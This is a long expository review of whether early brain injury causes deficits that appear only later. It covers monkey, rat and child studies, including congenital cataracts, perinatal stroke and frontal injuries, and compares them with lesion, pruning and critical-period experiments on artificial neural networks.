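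The age at surgery may explain the conflict. Normal infant monkeys improve at this task between about six weeks and four months of age. Goldman operated at two months, midway through this period, and Diamond at its end. Cortex removed at two months may not yet have been doing much, and another region could have learned the task instead. Diamond also tested her monkeys one month after surgery, while Goldman waited ten. Goldman's monkeys might have been impaired at five months, recovered by 12 and become impaired again by 28. Retesting monkeys like Diamond's at one year and again at two and a half would help to settle this. The late deficit in Goldman's monkeys is better established than the claim that the removed cortex would not have been in use before the deficit appeared.

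### Injuries that heal or that the brain grows around

Goldman also found that a lesion made early enough might never cause a deficit. Goldman and Galkin (1978), in *Prenatal removal of frontal association cortex in the fetal rhesus monkey*, operated on four fetuses between the 102nd and 119th days after conception and returned them to the womb. In one, they removed the future dorsolateral cortex on both sides at day 106, about two months before birth. Throughout its later development, this monkey performed as well as unoperated monkeys of the same age or older.

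The monkey's brain had reorganised. When surgery took place by day 106, extra folds appeared in intact regions, some as far away as the back of the brain. A group of cells in the thalamus that normally sends fibres to the dorsolateral cortex also survived almost in full, although these cells die when the same surgery is done after birth. Goldman and Galkin suggested that the fibres might have connected to other targets. A brain rebuilt in this way no longer depends on the missing region, so in the formula g stays near zero at every age. The evidence about behaviour, however, comes from only one monkey.

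In rats, earlier brain injury can have milder or more severe effects than later injury, depending on the type of damage. Fitch and colleagues deprived one side of the brain of blood and oxygen in rats at two stages of development, corresponding to a premature and a full-term human baby. Both groups became worse at processing rapid sounds, but the deficit disappeared by adulthood in the rats injured at the earlier stage and was permanent in the others. When the researchers instead damaged small areas of cortex on both sides, rats injured while neurons were still migrating had worse hearing than those injured afterward.

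### Damage to the hippocampus that shows after puberty

The best-known rodent example of a delayed defect involves the ventral hippocampus, the part most closely connected to the prefrontal cortex. In 1993 Barbara Lipska, Daniel Weinberger and a colleague injected a toxin into this area in week-old rats. The rats were no more active than controls at 35 days, before puberty, but by 56 days, after puberty, they were more active in unfamiliar surroundings, after the mild stress of an injection and after a dose of amphetamine.

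Lipska and Weinberger proposed that the prefrontal cortex, which the toxin never touched, develops abnormally because it lacks normal input from the damaged hippocampus. A lesion in one part of a brain would then deprive another part of input, and the harm would appear when the deprived part matured. In Goldman's explanation, the late-maturing region is the one destroyed, and the defect appears when it fails to take up its role.

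The two psychiatric researchers proposed these rats as a model of schizophrenia, which also tends to begin after puberty and which some theories trace to a disturbance early in life. The main criticism is that people with schizophrenia do not have a destroyed hippocampus. The differences found in their brains are much subtler and more widespread. Overactivity in a rat is also only loosely comparable to hallucinations or disordered thought, and a drug that calms the rats may not help patients. These objections to the comparison with schizophrenia do not affect the observation that rats with a known injury behaved normally at one age and abnormally on the same measure three weeks later. But the normal result at 35 days covers only activity, and a memory test might have revealed a problem sooner.

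### Blinded rats and the choice of test

Hebb had his own evidence from rats that whether early damage shows can depend on the test. He blinded some rats in infancy and others as adults. The groups did not differ on two learning tasks, but on a broader test of problem-solving, each of the three rats blinded as adults did better than all four blinded in infancy.

If the age at blinding made no difference, the three late-blinded rats would have a 1 in 35 chance of taking the top three places. The result is suggestive, but less so given that two other tasks showed no difference. Hebb took it as a sign that early vision improves later problem-solving even in an animal that can no longer see. Blinding is deprivation rather than a brain lesion, so the experiment bears only indirectly on his claim about brain tissue. It also doesn't show a delayed effect, because he could compare the groups only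 after he had blinded the second one.

A more recent experiment has the same form. In *Impaired Cognitive Flexibility After Neonatal Perirhinal Lesions in Rhesus Macaques* (Weiss, White and colleagues, 2019), six monkeys lost much of the perirhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus, in their second week of life. At 9 to 16 years old they learned to choose between shapes on a screen, with irrelevant lines laid over them. They did as well as five controls when the correct shape changed and when new shapes appeared. When the lines began to matter instead of the shapes, the lesioned monkeys made 200.5 errors on average, against 74.4 for the controls, though one of the six made fewer than any control. The other seven stages of the test did not reveal the defect. It could have been present since infancy, but the monkeys were tested on the switch from shapes to lines only as adults, so we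 don't know when it began.

### What small groups can show

Groups of four can be enough to show a late deficit. If four lesioned monkeys all do worse than four controls, the probability of that ordering by chance is 1 in 70. But showing that a defect was delayed also requires showing that the animals were normal to begin with, and small groups are much worse for that. When two groups of four have the same average score, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference still extends about 1.7 standard deviations in each direction, or about 26 points on a human IQ test. The finding that Goldman's dorsolateral group did not differ significantly from controls at 15 months is therefore weak evidence of normal performance, especially as one of the four was severely impaired. The finding that all four did badly at 28 months is much firmer.

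A larger experiment could contradict the pattern if lesioned monkeys already did worse than controls at 12 months on a sufficiently sensitive test, or if they still did as well as controls in adulthood. The first result would mean that the defect was present early but earlier tests missed it. Even if the late deficit were real, Goldman's explanation would be less likely if cooling the dorsolateral cortex impaired a one-year-old as much as an adult, or if the deficit appeared at a fixed interval after surgery regardless of the animal's age.

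A failure to find late harm is informative only if the same lesion harms adults. Kazama and Bachevalier (2012), in *Preserved stimulus-reward and reversal learning*, had larger groups and a longer follow-up than Goldman. They removed two orbital areas from six monkeys in the second week of life and tested them at three months and three years on a task in which the rewarded object keeps changing. The monkeys performed normally at both ages, and on a harder version at three years. Earlier studies that found orbital deficits used larger lesions, and removing only these two areas does not impair adult monkeys either, so the result does not contradict those studies. L is zero in the formula, so Goldman's explanation predicts no deficit at any age.

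## Children followed for years after early damage

The idea of a critical period in vision comes from experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel ran on kittens in the 1960s. They stitched one of a kitten's eyelids shut, opened it weeks or months later and recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. In a normal cat, most of these cells respond to both eyes, but in the kittens nearly all responded only to the eye that had stayed open. At the most sensitive age, around the fourth and fifth weeks of life, closing an eye for three or four days sharply weakened its influence on the cells. After about three months of age, closing it no longer had this effect. These results show that the harm depends on the age at which the eye is closed. Hubel and Wiesel found the harm as soon as they looked for it, and the evidence that such harm can also appear late came from children.

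### Babies born with cataracts

In *How the Baby Learns to See*, the psychologist Daphne Maurer describes her studies of children born with dense cataracts in both eyes. The cataracts blocked all patterned light until surgeons removed them, usually in the first year of life, and fitted the babies with contact lenses. The deprivation therefore had a known beginning and end, and Maurer could follow the children for decades.

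Maurer measured acuity, the ability to see fine detail, by showing babies a striped patch beside a plain grey one. Babies prefer to look at stripes, so the experimenter narrows them until the preference disappears. When the treated babies first saw, their acuity was that of a newborn, whether they had surgery at one month or at nine. One hour of seeing raised it to the level of a typical six-week-old. It then improved faster than normal, and by the first birthday almost all the children were within normal limits. Their parents and doctors thought they had recovered completely.

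The improvement stopped at about age two. Acuity in children with normal eyes keeps improving until about seven, so a gap opened that seems to be permanent. Maurer calls this a sleeper effect and suggests that early input sets up or preserves the connections that later learning needs. Unlike most sleeper effects, this one involves an ability that infants already have. Normal one-year-olds can do the test, and the treated children did about as well at that age. They may still have been slightly behind, because a group can be within the normal range but below its middle.

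Maurer's other main result concerns global motion, the ability to see the overall direction of a group, such as a flock of birds, when its parts also move in other ways. The test is a screen of dots, some of which drift in one direction while the rest move at random. Adults with normal eyes can tell the direction when 8% of the dots move together. Adults who were born with cataracts in both eyes need 40 to 50%. The review *Global processing in amblyopia* reports that their poor acuity does not explain this, and that people born with a cataract in only one eye have a much milder deficit, with a threshold about 1.6 times normal.

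Some children develop cataracts after a period of normal sight, so researchers can compare the effects of visual deprivation at different ages. *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* describes a study in which people deprived from birth for three to eight months had a strong motion deficit, but people who lost their sight between 8 and 57 months of age did not. However, cataracts that begin at any age up to about ten years leave some lasting loss of acuity.

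| Ability | Age at which it normally stops improving | Age after which deprivation does no lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | About 7 years | About 10 years |
| Global motion | About 12 years | Under 1 year |

For both global motion and acuity, the period of vulnerability differs from the period of development. Global motion keeps improving for more than a decade after early blindness stops being a danger to it. Acuity remains vulnerable for about three years after it reaches the adult level, which Maurer attributes to connections that still need input to consolidate. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Hebb's establishment claim, because an ability that is already built can still be lost, although Hebb was writing about lesions, not missing input. The later the cataracts begin, the less they harm acuity, so its critical period ends gradually.

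Maurer says that testing at only one age would have misled her group. If they had tested the children only at their first birthday, for example, they would have concluded that acuity recovers fully from early blindness.

Even repeated tests can miss an effect of early damage if they measure only performance. Adults treated for congenital cataracts are almost as fast and accurate as other people at telling faces from random patterns. But scalp recordings show that their brains respond far more strongly to faces than normal, and the response is larger in people who were deprived of vision for longer after birth. Maurer suggests that they need more neural activity than usual to reach a normal result. The link with the length of deprivation makes it likely that the early blindness caused the difference. The difference does not yet appear as a gap in scores, though it might in a task that left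 no neural activity to spare.

The losses are also less permanent than they seemed. Maurer and her colleagues asked seven adults who had spent their first 3 to 10 months without patterned vision to play a first-person shooter for 40 hours over four weeks. Their acuity, contrast sensitivity, motion perception and face recognition improved overall, but their peripheral vision and binocular depth perception did not. Maurer describes no comparison group that repeated the tests without playing, so practice at the tests may account for some of the gain. Still, the gains in several abilities contradicted her assumption that a brain too old to be harmed by deprivation would also be too old to be helped.

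### IQ after damage to one side of the brain

Children with lesions from birth are a closer parallel to Goldman's monkeys, and researchers have mostly followed them with IQ tests. An IQ score already contains a comparison with other children. If a child scores x points on the test, the IQ is roughly

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s,

where m is the average number of points at that age and s is the standard deviation. Since the average child has an IQ of 100 at every age, the gap g is simply 100 − IQ.

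A falling IQ can mean that a child has lost skills, has stopped gaining them or is gaining them more slowly than other children. Suppose that five-year-olds average 20 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 5, and ten-year-olds average 40, with a standard deviation of 6. A child who scores 19 at five and 32 at ten has gained 13 points, but the child's IQ has fallen from 97 to 80. Bondi (2024) makes the same point about real scores in *Longitudinal Neurocognitive Trajectories in Perinatal Arterial Ischemic Stroke*.

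The best-known curves come from Banich and colleagues (1990), who found that children with congenital damage matched other children at six but were far behind by adolescence. But the curves compare different children at different ages. The older children may have had worse lesions or more seizures, or been tested because they were struggling at school. Banich and colleagues found no such decline with age in children injured after birth. This suggests that differences in who was tested don't fully explain the pattern, unless the two groups reached the clinic in different ways.

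Levine and colleagues (2005) tested the same fifteen children with early damage to one side of the brain twice, once before the age of seven and again several years later. The second scores were significantly lower. Children with large lesions had lower scores from the start, while those with smaller lesions and higher first scores fell further. Some of that extra fall is probably chance, because a child who does unusually well on one day tends to do less well on another. That kind of chance does not readily explain why the whole group's average fell.

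*Late emergence of cognitive deficits after unilateral neonatal stroke* reports a similar result for 26 children who had average scores as preschoolers. At school age, 69% had declined significantly on at least one IQ measure. Using several measures makes a chance decline more likely, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 69%. With five independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, about 23% of children would show a decline by chance.

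Other similar studies found stable scores. Muter, Taylor and Vargha-Khadem (1997), in *A longitudinal study of early intellectual development in hemiplegic children*, followed 38 children for two years, starting when they were three to five years old. The oldest were about seven at the end, the age at which the decline in other studies was only beginning, so the result is little evidence against that decline. *Intellectual stability in children with unilateral brain lesions* describes 26 children with normal or nearly normal IQs, though those with damage on the right side of the brain were more likely to decline in verbal IQ.

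Ballantyne and colleagues (2008) reported the result that is hardest to reconcile with Levine's. They retested 29 children who had strokes around birth and 24 healthy controls, in one comparison from preschool to school age, and found no overall decline. The controls matter because children move to a different IQ test as they grow up, and the new test alone could lower their scores. Ballantyne and colleagues did find that seizures limited the children's recovery.

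Bondi's study is much larger, with 208 people aged 2 to 25 who had strokes around birth. In her model, IQ at first falls by about two points a year (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.2), and the fitted curve drops from about 90 at age five to about 80 at fifteen. However, 101 of the 208 took only one test, so part of the curve rests on comparing different people, as in Banich's study. Only 22 took a fourth test, and families may have been more likely to return if their child was struggling. The curve's starting value, near 100 at birth, is also an extrapolation. The average was already 88 at the first test, taken at a median age of about five.

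*Brain Lesions and IQ* extends the comparison to adults with a larger set of cases. It covers 725 people with damage to one side of the brain, from infants to people in their eighties, 240 of whom had taken IQ tests more than once. Early lesions were associated with a decline in IQ over time, even after accounting for the lesion's size, side and cause. The cases came from hospital charts and published reports, which have the same weakness as Bondi's retests, since doctors are more likely to retest and write up patients who worry them.

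On balance, this evidence suggests that the gap widens in many children, though probably not in all. It seldom shows the gap starting from zero. In both Bondi's study and Ballantyne's, seizures affected how children's scores changed, so the original lesion may not be the only cause of a decline in a child with epilepsy.

### Early damage to the frontal lobes

Some of the most striking cases of late defects involve frontal injuries. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before the age of sixteen months. One, a woman, seemed to recover within days, and her parents first noticed a problem when she was three and did not respond to punishment. According to a summary by Bonnier and colleagues, both adults made poor decisions, had little control over their behaviour and reacted abnormally to emotional situations, but their intellect,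 memory, language and perception tested as normal.

Boes, Grafft and colleagues (2011) followed a boy known as B.W. from the age of eleven and described him in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*. Part of the lower inner surface of his left frontal lobe had formed wrongly before birth. He reached his milestones on time. At four he began to have seizures, and doctors judged his brain scan to be normal. At six he started to steal, lie and fly into rages, which his parents thought out of character. By eleven he was setting fires and had attacked his father with a wrench. Another look at the scan, seven years after it was made, revealed the malformation.

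B.W.'s parents were attentive and none of his five brothers and sisters behaved like this, which makes some other explanations less likely. His results on standard tests were almost normal, with a verbal IQ of 94 and a non-verbal IQ of 116, and he did better than most people at a card-sorting task often used to detect frontal damage. But he failed at a gambling game in which players must learn from their losses which decks of cards to avoid, and he had some difficulty planning ahead. His seizures complicate the case because they became more frequent as his behaviour worsened. When surgeons later removed the abnormal tissue, they also found misshapen neurons in the left temporal lobe, in an area where the scans had shown nothing.

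Boes and colleagues compared B.W. with two adults who had acquired lesions of similar size in nearly the same place, and whose everyday problems were mild or absent. They suggest that an adult can draw on social experience gained while the region still worked, which is close to Hebb's argument. But the two adults presumably did not have B.W.'s temporal damage, and three cases are too few to test the explanation.

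Children do not always get worse after an early frontal injury. Bonnier and colleagues describe a boy who lost much of his right upper frontal cortex at seven. His working memory and planning improved over the next eight years, although he was left impulsive and inattentive. Another child, with a small right frontal injury at three, had normal IQ scores for the next three years. He coped well with familiar tasks but tended to lose track of his plan on unfamiliar ones, and his difficulties grew as the demands on him became more complex.

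### Was the deficit there all along?

That last child fits a simpler account of growing into a deficit, in which the damage impairs something from the beginning but the defect goes untested until demands rise. A toddler with poor self-control is hard to tell from other toddlers, but a twelve-year-old with the same weakness stands out. Boes and colleagues consider both possibilities for B.W. and think subtle differences in early childhood are more likely than a region that had not yet come into use. They point to the fourteen-month-old, described by Anderson, Aksan and colleagues, who had normal milestones but did badly in the laboratory.

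*Early cognitive outcome after neonatal stroke* tested 27 children who had strokes as newborns and found lower motor scores than normal at 12 months, and lower mental and motor scores at 24 months. The neuropsychologist Robyn Westmacott told the magazine Chatelaine that her group's research showed a similar pattern. Two-year-olds had subtle difficulties with tasks such as matching shapes, preschoolers did not differ significantly from other children in overall IQ, and schoolchildren again scored lower. Since difficulties had appeared before preschool age, the children may have caught up and then fallen behind again, but it is simpler to suppose that preschool IQ tests are poor at detecting the impairments the stroke caused.

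IQ scores cannot settle this, even when the same children take the tests at different ages, because a test for teenagers requires more abstract reasoning and faster work than one for preschoolers. The cases of the two adults in the 1999 report cannot settle it either, because they had no laboratory tests as small children, and B.W. had none before the age of eleven.

The Belgian boy who fell at nineteen months is more useful, because Bonnier and colleagues recorded both his behaviour at home and his test scores. His parents called him hyperactive two months after the fall, years before any test of self-control showed a problem. Much of the apparent delay came from the tests. At eight he showed a clear weakness on a computer task in which a child presses a key for one picture and holds back for others, but he had not taken it before.

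One test of self-control did stay the same from the age of six. The boy named the colours of 45 rectangles, and then the true colours of 45 wrongly coloured fruits, saying "yellow" for a green banana, for example. The second part required him to suppress the urge to name the colour he saw.

| Age | Rectangles | Fruits | Extra time for fruits | Fruit time compared with children his age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
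| 6 years 7 months | 65 s | 97 s | 32 s | 0.8 standard deviations worse |
| 8 years 3 months | 36 s | 82 s | 46 s | 2.8 standard deviations worse |
| 9 years 8 months | 35 s | 83 s | 48 s | 2.9 standard deviations worse |

Between six and eight he became faster at the fruit task, but other children improved far more. The task had not changed, so rising demands cannot explain the gap, and Bonnier and colleagues report no new injury in those months. This is the pattern of a delayed defect, but it comes from one child on one task. If healthy six-year-olds vary greatly in how long they take, the test may have missed his weakness at that age. He was restless at home, so some of his self-control was probably poor all along, even if this skill fell behind later.

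Acuity in the cataract children is the clearest case of delay. The stripes are the same at every age, healthy infants could do the first test, and the children continued to see normally patterned light between tests. A harder test at the first birthday would not have exposed the gap, because healthy one-year-olds could not see the finer stripes either. The children's brains were presumably already different, and recordings of brain activity might have detected this, but their acuity had not yet fallen behind.

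For frontal injuries, a similar test would involve giving infants laboratory tasks like those the fourteen-month-old did, then following them through adolescence. If only the children who had done badly as infants had trouble later, most of these defects would be ones that were present early but not tested for. The case for delay would be much stronger if trouble also appeared in children who had done as well as their peers on sensitive tasks and had no new seizures or injuries.

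## Removing parts of a network before and after it has learned

Researchers can remove the same share of a network's connections before, during or after training, which clinicians cannot do with a brain. If Hebb's establishment claim holds for networks, some amount of damage should prevent a network from learning a task but leave a network that has already learned it still able to perform it. Psychologists have often tested such damage on small networks that learn the English past tense. Most verbs follow a rule (talk, talked), but some do not (go, went), and the network has to learn both kinds using the same connections.

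### The same lesion before and after training

The most direct comparison gave the opposite of Hebb's prediction. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, trained a network of about 9,500 connections on 500 invented verbs, 410 of them regular. Input units coded the sound of the verb and sent signals through a middle layer of hidden units to output units, which coded its past tense. Intact networks learned all the regular verbs. Removing a random 2.5% of the connections from a trained network lowered its score on regular verbs to about 90%. When connections were removed before training, it took a loss of 80% to lower the score that far.

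The connections of an untrained network hold no knowledge yet. Removing most of them limits what the network can learn, but training can then fit the remaining connections to the task. Removing connections after training takes away some that already store what the network has learned.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also tried two kinds of damage that left every connection in place. They added random noise to the activity of the hidden units, which ranges from 0 to 1, and they made the units respond more sharply to small changes in their input.

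| Damage | Present from the start of training | Added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections removed | 80% removed: regular verbs at about 90% | 2.5% removed: regular verbs at about 90% |
| Noise in the hidden units | Standard deviation 0.075: regular verbs at 90%. At 0.2 the network learned nothing | Standard deviation 0.25: regular verbs at 87%. At 0.7 the network still got some verbs right |
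| Sharper responses | Little effect | Irregular verbs of the hide–hid type fell from 100% to 30% |

Noise did far more harm when it was present from the start than when it was added after learning, because the network never had a reliable signal to learn from. Hebb also predicted that early damage would be worse, but his claim was about lost tissue, and noise doesn't remove any part of the network. So even in one small network learning one task, whether early damage is worse depends on the kind of damage.

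The lesion comparison is also biased against the trained network, which had no further training after it lost its connections, whereas Hebb's adult patients had time to recover. A fairer experiment would give every network the same amount of training after the lesion.

### A weakness that the vocabulary test missed

In a second experiment, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith gave the network two routes from input to output, a direct one and one through hidden units. Intact networks came to use the direct route more for regular verbs and the indirect route more for irregular verbs. When the researchers damaged one route before training, the other took over part of its work, and the network did somewhat worse on every kind of verb.

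They then removed half the connections of one route from each trained network. Scores fell more in networks with early damage than in networks without it, even when the damaged networks had reached reasonable scores by the end of training. The early damage had by then used up their reserves, an untested defect that testing them on verbs could not reveal and that showed only after a second injury. Hebb expected a lesion to leave an adult's cell assemblies similarly short of reserves.

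Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith intended their simulations as a criticism of the assumption that when one mental function fails to develop in a child, the rest of the mind develops normally. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003), a reply, argues that no developmental disorder provides evidence for their view and that the available evidence supports the assumption. This is a reason not to apply the result to children, but it does not change what happened in the networks. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith themselves describe a network in which neither route could have covered for the other, because one handled an object's position and the other its colour and shape, and neither had the information the other needed. A remaining part can compensate only if it can do the missing part's work, as the healthy hemisphere can after a stroke at birth.

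### Lesions partway through learning

In the early 1990s the psychologist Virginia Marchman lesioned networks at different points as they were trained to form past tenses. According to Thomas's *Competition as a Mechanism for Producing Sensitive Periods in Connectionist Models*, she concluded that networks recover more slowly the later they are damaged. But a network damaged near the end of a fixed course of training also has less time to recover, so the network's age and the time since its injury are as hard to separate as they are in children.

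Thomas and Johnson (2006), in *The computational modelling of sensitive periods*, removed this problem. They took a two-route network that normally trained for 500 epochs (passes through the full set of verbs) and removed 75% of its connections at one of eight points, from before the first epoch to epoch 490. Every network then had 500 more epochs to recover. Regular verbs recovered about equally well whenever the damage occurred. Irregular verbs recovered less well after later damage, and the decline was steeper for verbs like "hit" and "sing" than for very frequent ones like "go". Early damage therefore did no more harm than late damage, and less harm to irregular verbs, which agrees with the Kennard principle rather than with Hebb.

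The age effect came from a feature that the modellers had built in. From epoch 100 onwards, any connection with a strength below 0.5 had a 5% chance of disappearing at each epoch, in imitation of the way a growing brain sheds unused connections. At that rate half of the weak connections are gone within 14 epochs. If a share p of the connections is left when the lesion comes, the share that survives is

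0.25 × p,

so a late lesion leaves fewer connections than an early one. After an early lesion the network also came to use more of the survivors, and fewer of them disappeared later. When Thomas and Johnson switched this loss off, the age at the lesion no longer mattered for any kind of verb. When they instead gave the indirect route fewer units, it mattered for all of them, including the regular ones.

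In this model, then, a sensitive period appeared only when connections were scarce. The experiment does not show whether damage had delayed effects, because the reported scores are only from the end of training or the end of recovery.

Thomas's work on competition suggests how a shortage of capacity could produce such a defect. Networks with 30, 50 or 100 hidden units learned one set of verbs and then a second set, which either replaced the first or was added to it. Having to keep the first set slowed the learning of the second. This did not affect the final score of networks with 100 hidden units, but smaller networks were more impaired. Starting with 30 hidden units instead of 100 is much like losing 70% of them before training. A network that small might do well at first and show a deficit only when the second set was introduced. To demonstrate this, an experimenter would have to show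 that the small networks had matched the large ones on the first set.

### A model in which early lesions do more harm

*Establishing, versus maintaining, brain function* (Varier, Kaiser and Forsyth, 2011) tests Hebb's claim and reports the result he predicted. In the model, a sheet of 400 artificial neurons represents the motor cortex and drives six muscles of a simulated arm, and the arm's position feeds back to the cortex through a second sheet. The model has no task and no right answers. Connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, and over about 800 cycles the neurons that drive the same muscle form clusters.

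The researchers destroyed between 1% and 16% of the motor neurons after 80, 160, 320, 480 or 640 cycles, then ran the model to cycle 1,000. They compared each lesioned model with an undamaged control that had the same random starting weights. For lesions of the same size, earlier ones left muscle activity further from the control's. Scattered lesions did more harm than a single patch of the same total size, especially early on.

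These results have the same cause. At the start all activity is close to zero, and a neuron needs active neighbours before it can become strongly active, so losing one can keep it silent. In the mature model a neuron depends much less on its neighbours, and those most strongly connected to it tend to drive the same muscles, so they can replace one another. With a scattered lesion, more of the surviving neurons also lose a neighbour. The past-tense networks don't depend on neighbours in this way, because their training rule corrects errors directly through whatever connections remain. This may be why the two kinds of model give different results for early damage.

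Varier and colleagues also looked for delayed defects by comparing each model with its intact twin throughout development. After an early lesion, muscle activity developed fairly normally for up to a few hundred cycles and then became unstable, which never happened in the intact model. No new damage had occurred in between, so this looks like a delayed defect.

But an intact model is also nearly inactive at the start, and no gap can appear between the twins while both are close to zero. This may explain part of the quiet phase. Late lesions also had less time to cause problems. A model lesioned at cycle 80 ran for another 920 cycles and one lesioned at cycle 640 for only 360, so the run could have ended before an instability that takes a few hundred cycles to develop had appeared. Letting every model run for the same time after its lesion would show whether late lesions really are safer.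 The study also measured only how far muscle activity departed from normal, and the model's arm was never given a task.

### Pruning a trained network

Engineers remove connections to make networks smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. In the usual method, magnitude pruning, they train a network, delete the weights closest to zero, and train the rest a little longer to repair the damage. They often repeat the last two steps. This can remove over 90% of the weights of some image-recognition networks without reducing their accuracy.

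Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's trained network, by contrast, was impaired by losing 2.5% of its connections. Their lesions removed both important and unimportant connections, and the network had no chance to relearn. Pruning spares the important weights and allows retraining, so it shows roughly the smallest number of connections that can keep a function going, whereas a stroke does not selectively spare the tissue a patient most needs.

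If so few weights can perform a task, they might also be enough to learn it. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, tested this by resetting the remaining weights of pruned networks to their initial values and training them again.

1. Give a full network random starting weights, w, and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network and prune it. Record which connections survive.
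3. Set the surviving connections back to their values in w and train this sparse network alone.
4. For comparison, train a network with the same surviving connections but new random starting weights.

The sparse network reached about the same accuracy as the full one, in a similar number of training steps, when it was trained from its original starting weights, but it learned worse from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin called the successful combinations of connections and starting weights winning tickets. A large network contains so many combinations that some happen to suit the task well.

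The network with new weights supports Hebb's claim. The pruned network had shown that this number of connections was enough to do the task, but it was too few to learn the task equally well from an ordinary random start. The winning ticket qualifies the claim, because it had the same number of connections and did learn. In Hebb's terms, the number of fibres needed to establish a function depends on how strong each connection is at the start.

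An injured infant brain probably cannot benefit from this. Frankle and Carbin had to train the full network before they knew which connections to keep, and an early injury destroys tissue before any such selection. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many later studies support the hypothesis, but lists its application to large networks as an open problem.

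### Choosing the connections before training

If engineers could recognise a winning ticket in advance, they would not need to train the full network. Several methods try to do this by estimating from the untrained network which weights will matter. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared three of them (SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow), as well as magnitude pruning before training. All four did better than removing weights at random, but none matched the accuracy of magnitude pruning after training.

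The researchers then randomly shuffled, within each layer, the connections that each method had kept. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting weights did not reduce accuracy either. The methods were therefore useful for choosing how many connections to keep in each layer, but not for choosing which ones. Shuffling does reduce accuracy when the connections are chosen using a trained network.

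This partly restores Hebb's claim. A small set of connections can be enough to build a function, but so far the reliable way to find a good set has been to train a larger network first. The experiments compare accuracy on the task the networks were trained for, so they are evidence about whether early loss is worse, but not about whether a network pruned early would have trouble with a later task.

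### Pruning a language model while it learns

The same question has a practical form in language models, where engineers would like to save computing power by pruning during pretraining. *The Journey Matters* (2025) examines when to do it. Its starting point is the Chinchilla formula, which predicts the final loss of a model from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D that it trains on:

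loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

Here E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text, and the values of A, B, a and b are estimated from experiments. The formula assumes that N stays constant throughout pretraining. For a model that loses weights during pretraining, the study replaces N with the average number of weights over the full run.

Suppose that a model starts with 1,000 million weights and keeps them all for the first quarter of its training. It then loses them at a steady rate until 200 million remain at the three-quarter mark, and it keeps those to the end. Its average is

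(0.25 × 1,000) + (0.5 × 600) + (0.25 × 200) = 600 million.

According to the modified formula, the pruned model should finish with about the same loss as an unpruned model that had 600 million weights throughout training. The researchers trained four such matched pairs, and the models in each pair did finish with similar losses.

This is the best support for Hebb's claim among these network experiments. The pruned model in the example has 200 million weights but performs like a model three times its size, while a model that had only 200 million from the beginning would do worse. The removed weights still contributed to what the model learned. This evidence has the same limit as the other pruning results, because the engineers chose which weights to remove and removed them gradually.

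The study found that pruning works nearly as well as it can when it begins about a quarter of the way through training and ends about three quarters of the way through. The model then starts with all its weights and has time after pruning to adapt to having fewer. Schedules that differ too much from this can fail. Within the recommended range, however, the average counts a weight the same in an early week of training as in a later one, which does not suggest a sharply defined critical period.

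The two models in each of the four pairs match in final loss, but the experiments with weight decay showed that models with equal losses after pretraining can still differ after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on the same examples would be a simple test for a delayed defect.

### Suppressing one structure for part of training

Random lesions and pruning affect a network's general capacity. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines what happens when a language model loses one particular structure. The model learns by filling in missing words, and it uses attention, which lets it draw on other words in the sentence as it processes each one. During training, some of its attention units learn to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object.

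The model acquired this structure abruptly. The match between its attention and the grammar of the sentences rose and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling steeply. Soon afterwards, tests showed an improvement in the model's grammatical ability, which seemed to depend on the structure. If something had prevented the structure from forming, the harm would have stayed hidden until normal models acquired that ability, as in a sleeper effect.

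The researchers then suppressed the structure by adding a penalty to the loss whenever it began to form. When they kept the penalty throughout training, the model did not develop normal grammatical ability. When they applied it only briefly at the start and then let the structure form, the final model was better than one trained in the usual way. They suggest that the structure competes with other useful strategies, so a short delay may have helped by giving those strategies a chance to develop.

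Neither result shows a critical period. In the first, the suppression never ended, so the model had no chance to recover, and in the second, the early loss did no lasting harm.

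## Networks trained first on bad data and then on good data

The usual evidence for critical periods in neural networks comes from deprivation rather than lesions. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) modelled their experiment on childhood cataracts. Their network learned to sort the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into ten classes such as cats and trucks.

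### Blurred pictures first, sharp pictures later

1. Shrink each picture from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarge it again. This removes the fine detail but leaves the broad shapes and colours.
2. Train the network on these blurred pictures for N epochs.
3. Switch to the sharp pictures and train for another 160 epochs.
4. Measure the network's accuracy on pictures that it has not trained on, and compare it with a network that had only the 160 sharp epochs.

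All the networks therefore had the same amount of training on sharp pictures. A short period of blur did little harm, but if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy fell severely. The worst networks made about three times as many errors as the undamaged one.

This alone does not establish a critical period, because a larger N means more training on blurred pictures as well as a later switch to sharp ones. Achille and colleagues therefore blurred the pictures for a fixed 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. It did the most harm at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off. Experiments in which kittens lost the use of one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages give a curve of similar shape.

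The effect also appeared in a network that classified handwritten digits, in an 18-layer network of a more modern design, and in networks trained with Adam. It was stronger in networks with more layers.

### Why noise can do less harm than blur

Networks trained first on upside-down pictures, or on pictures with swapped class names (all cats labeled as trucks, for example), soon reached normal accuracy once the data were correct. Training first on random noise instead of pictures caused lasting harm, but much less than blur did.

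Achille and colleagues think this is because a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that photographs have no fine detail. After long training on blurred pictures, the network's first layer responded only to smooth, coarse patterns, and later training on sharp pictures did not change this.

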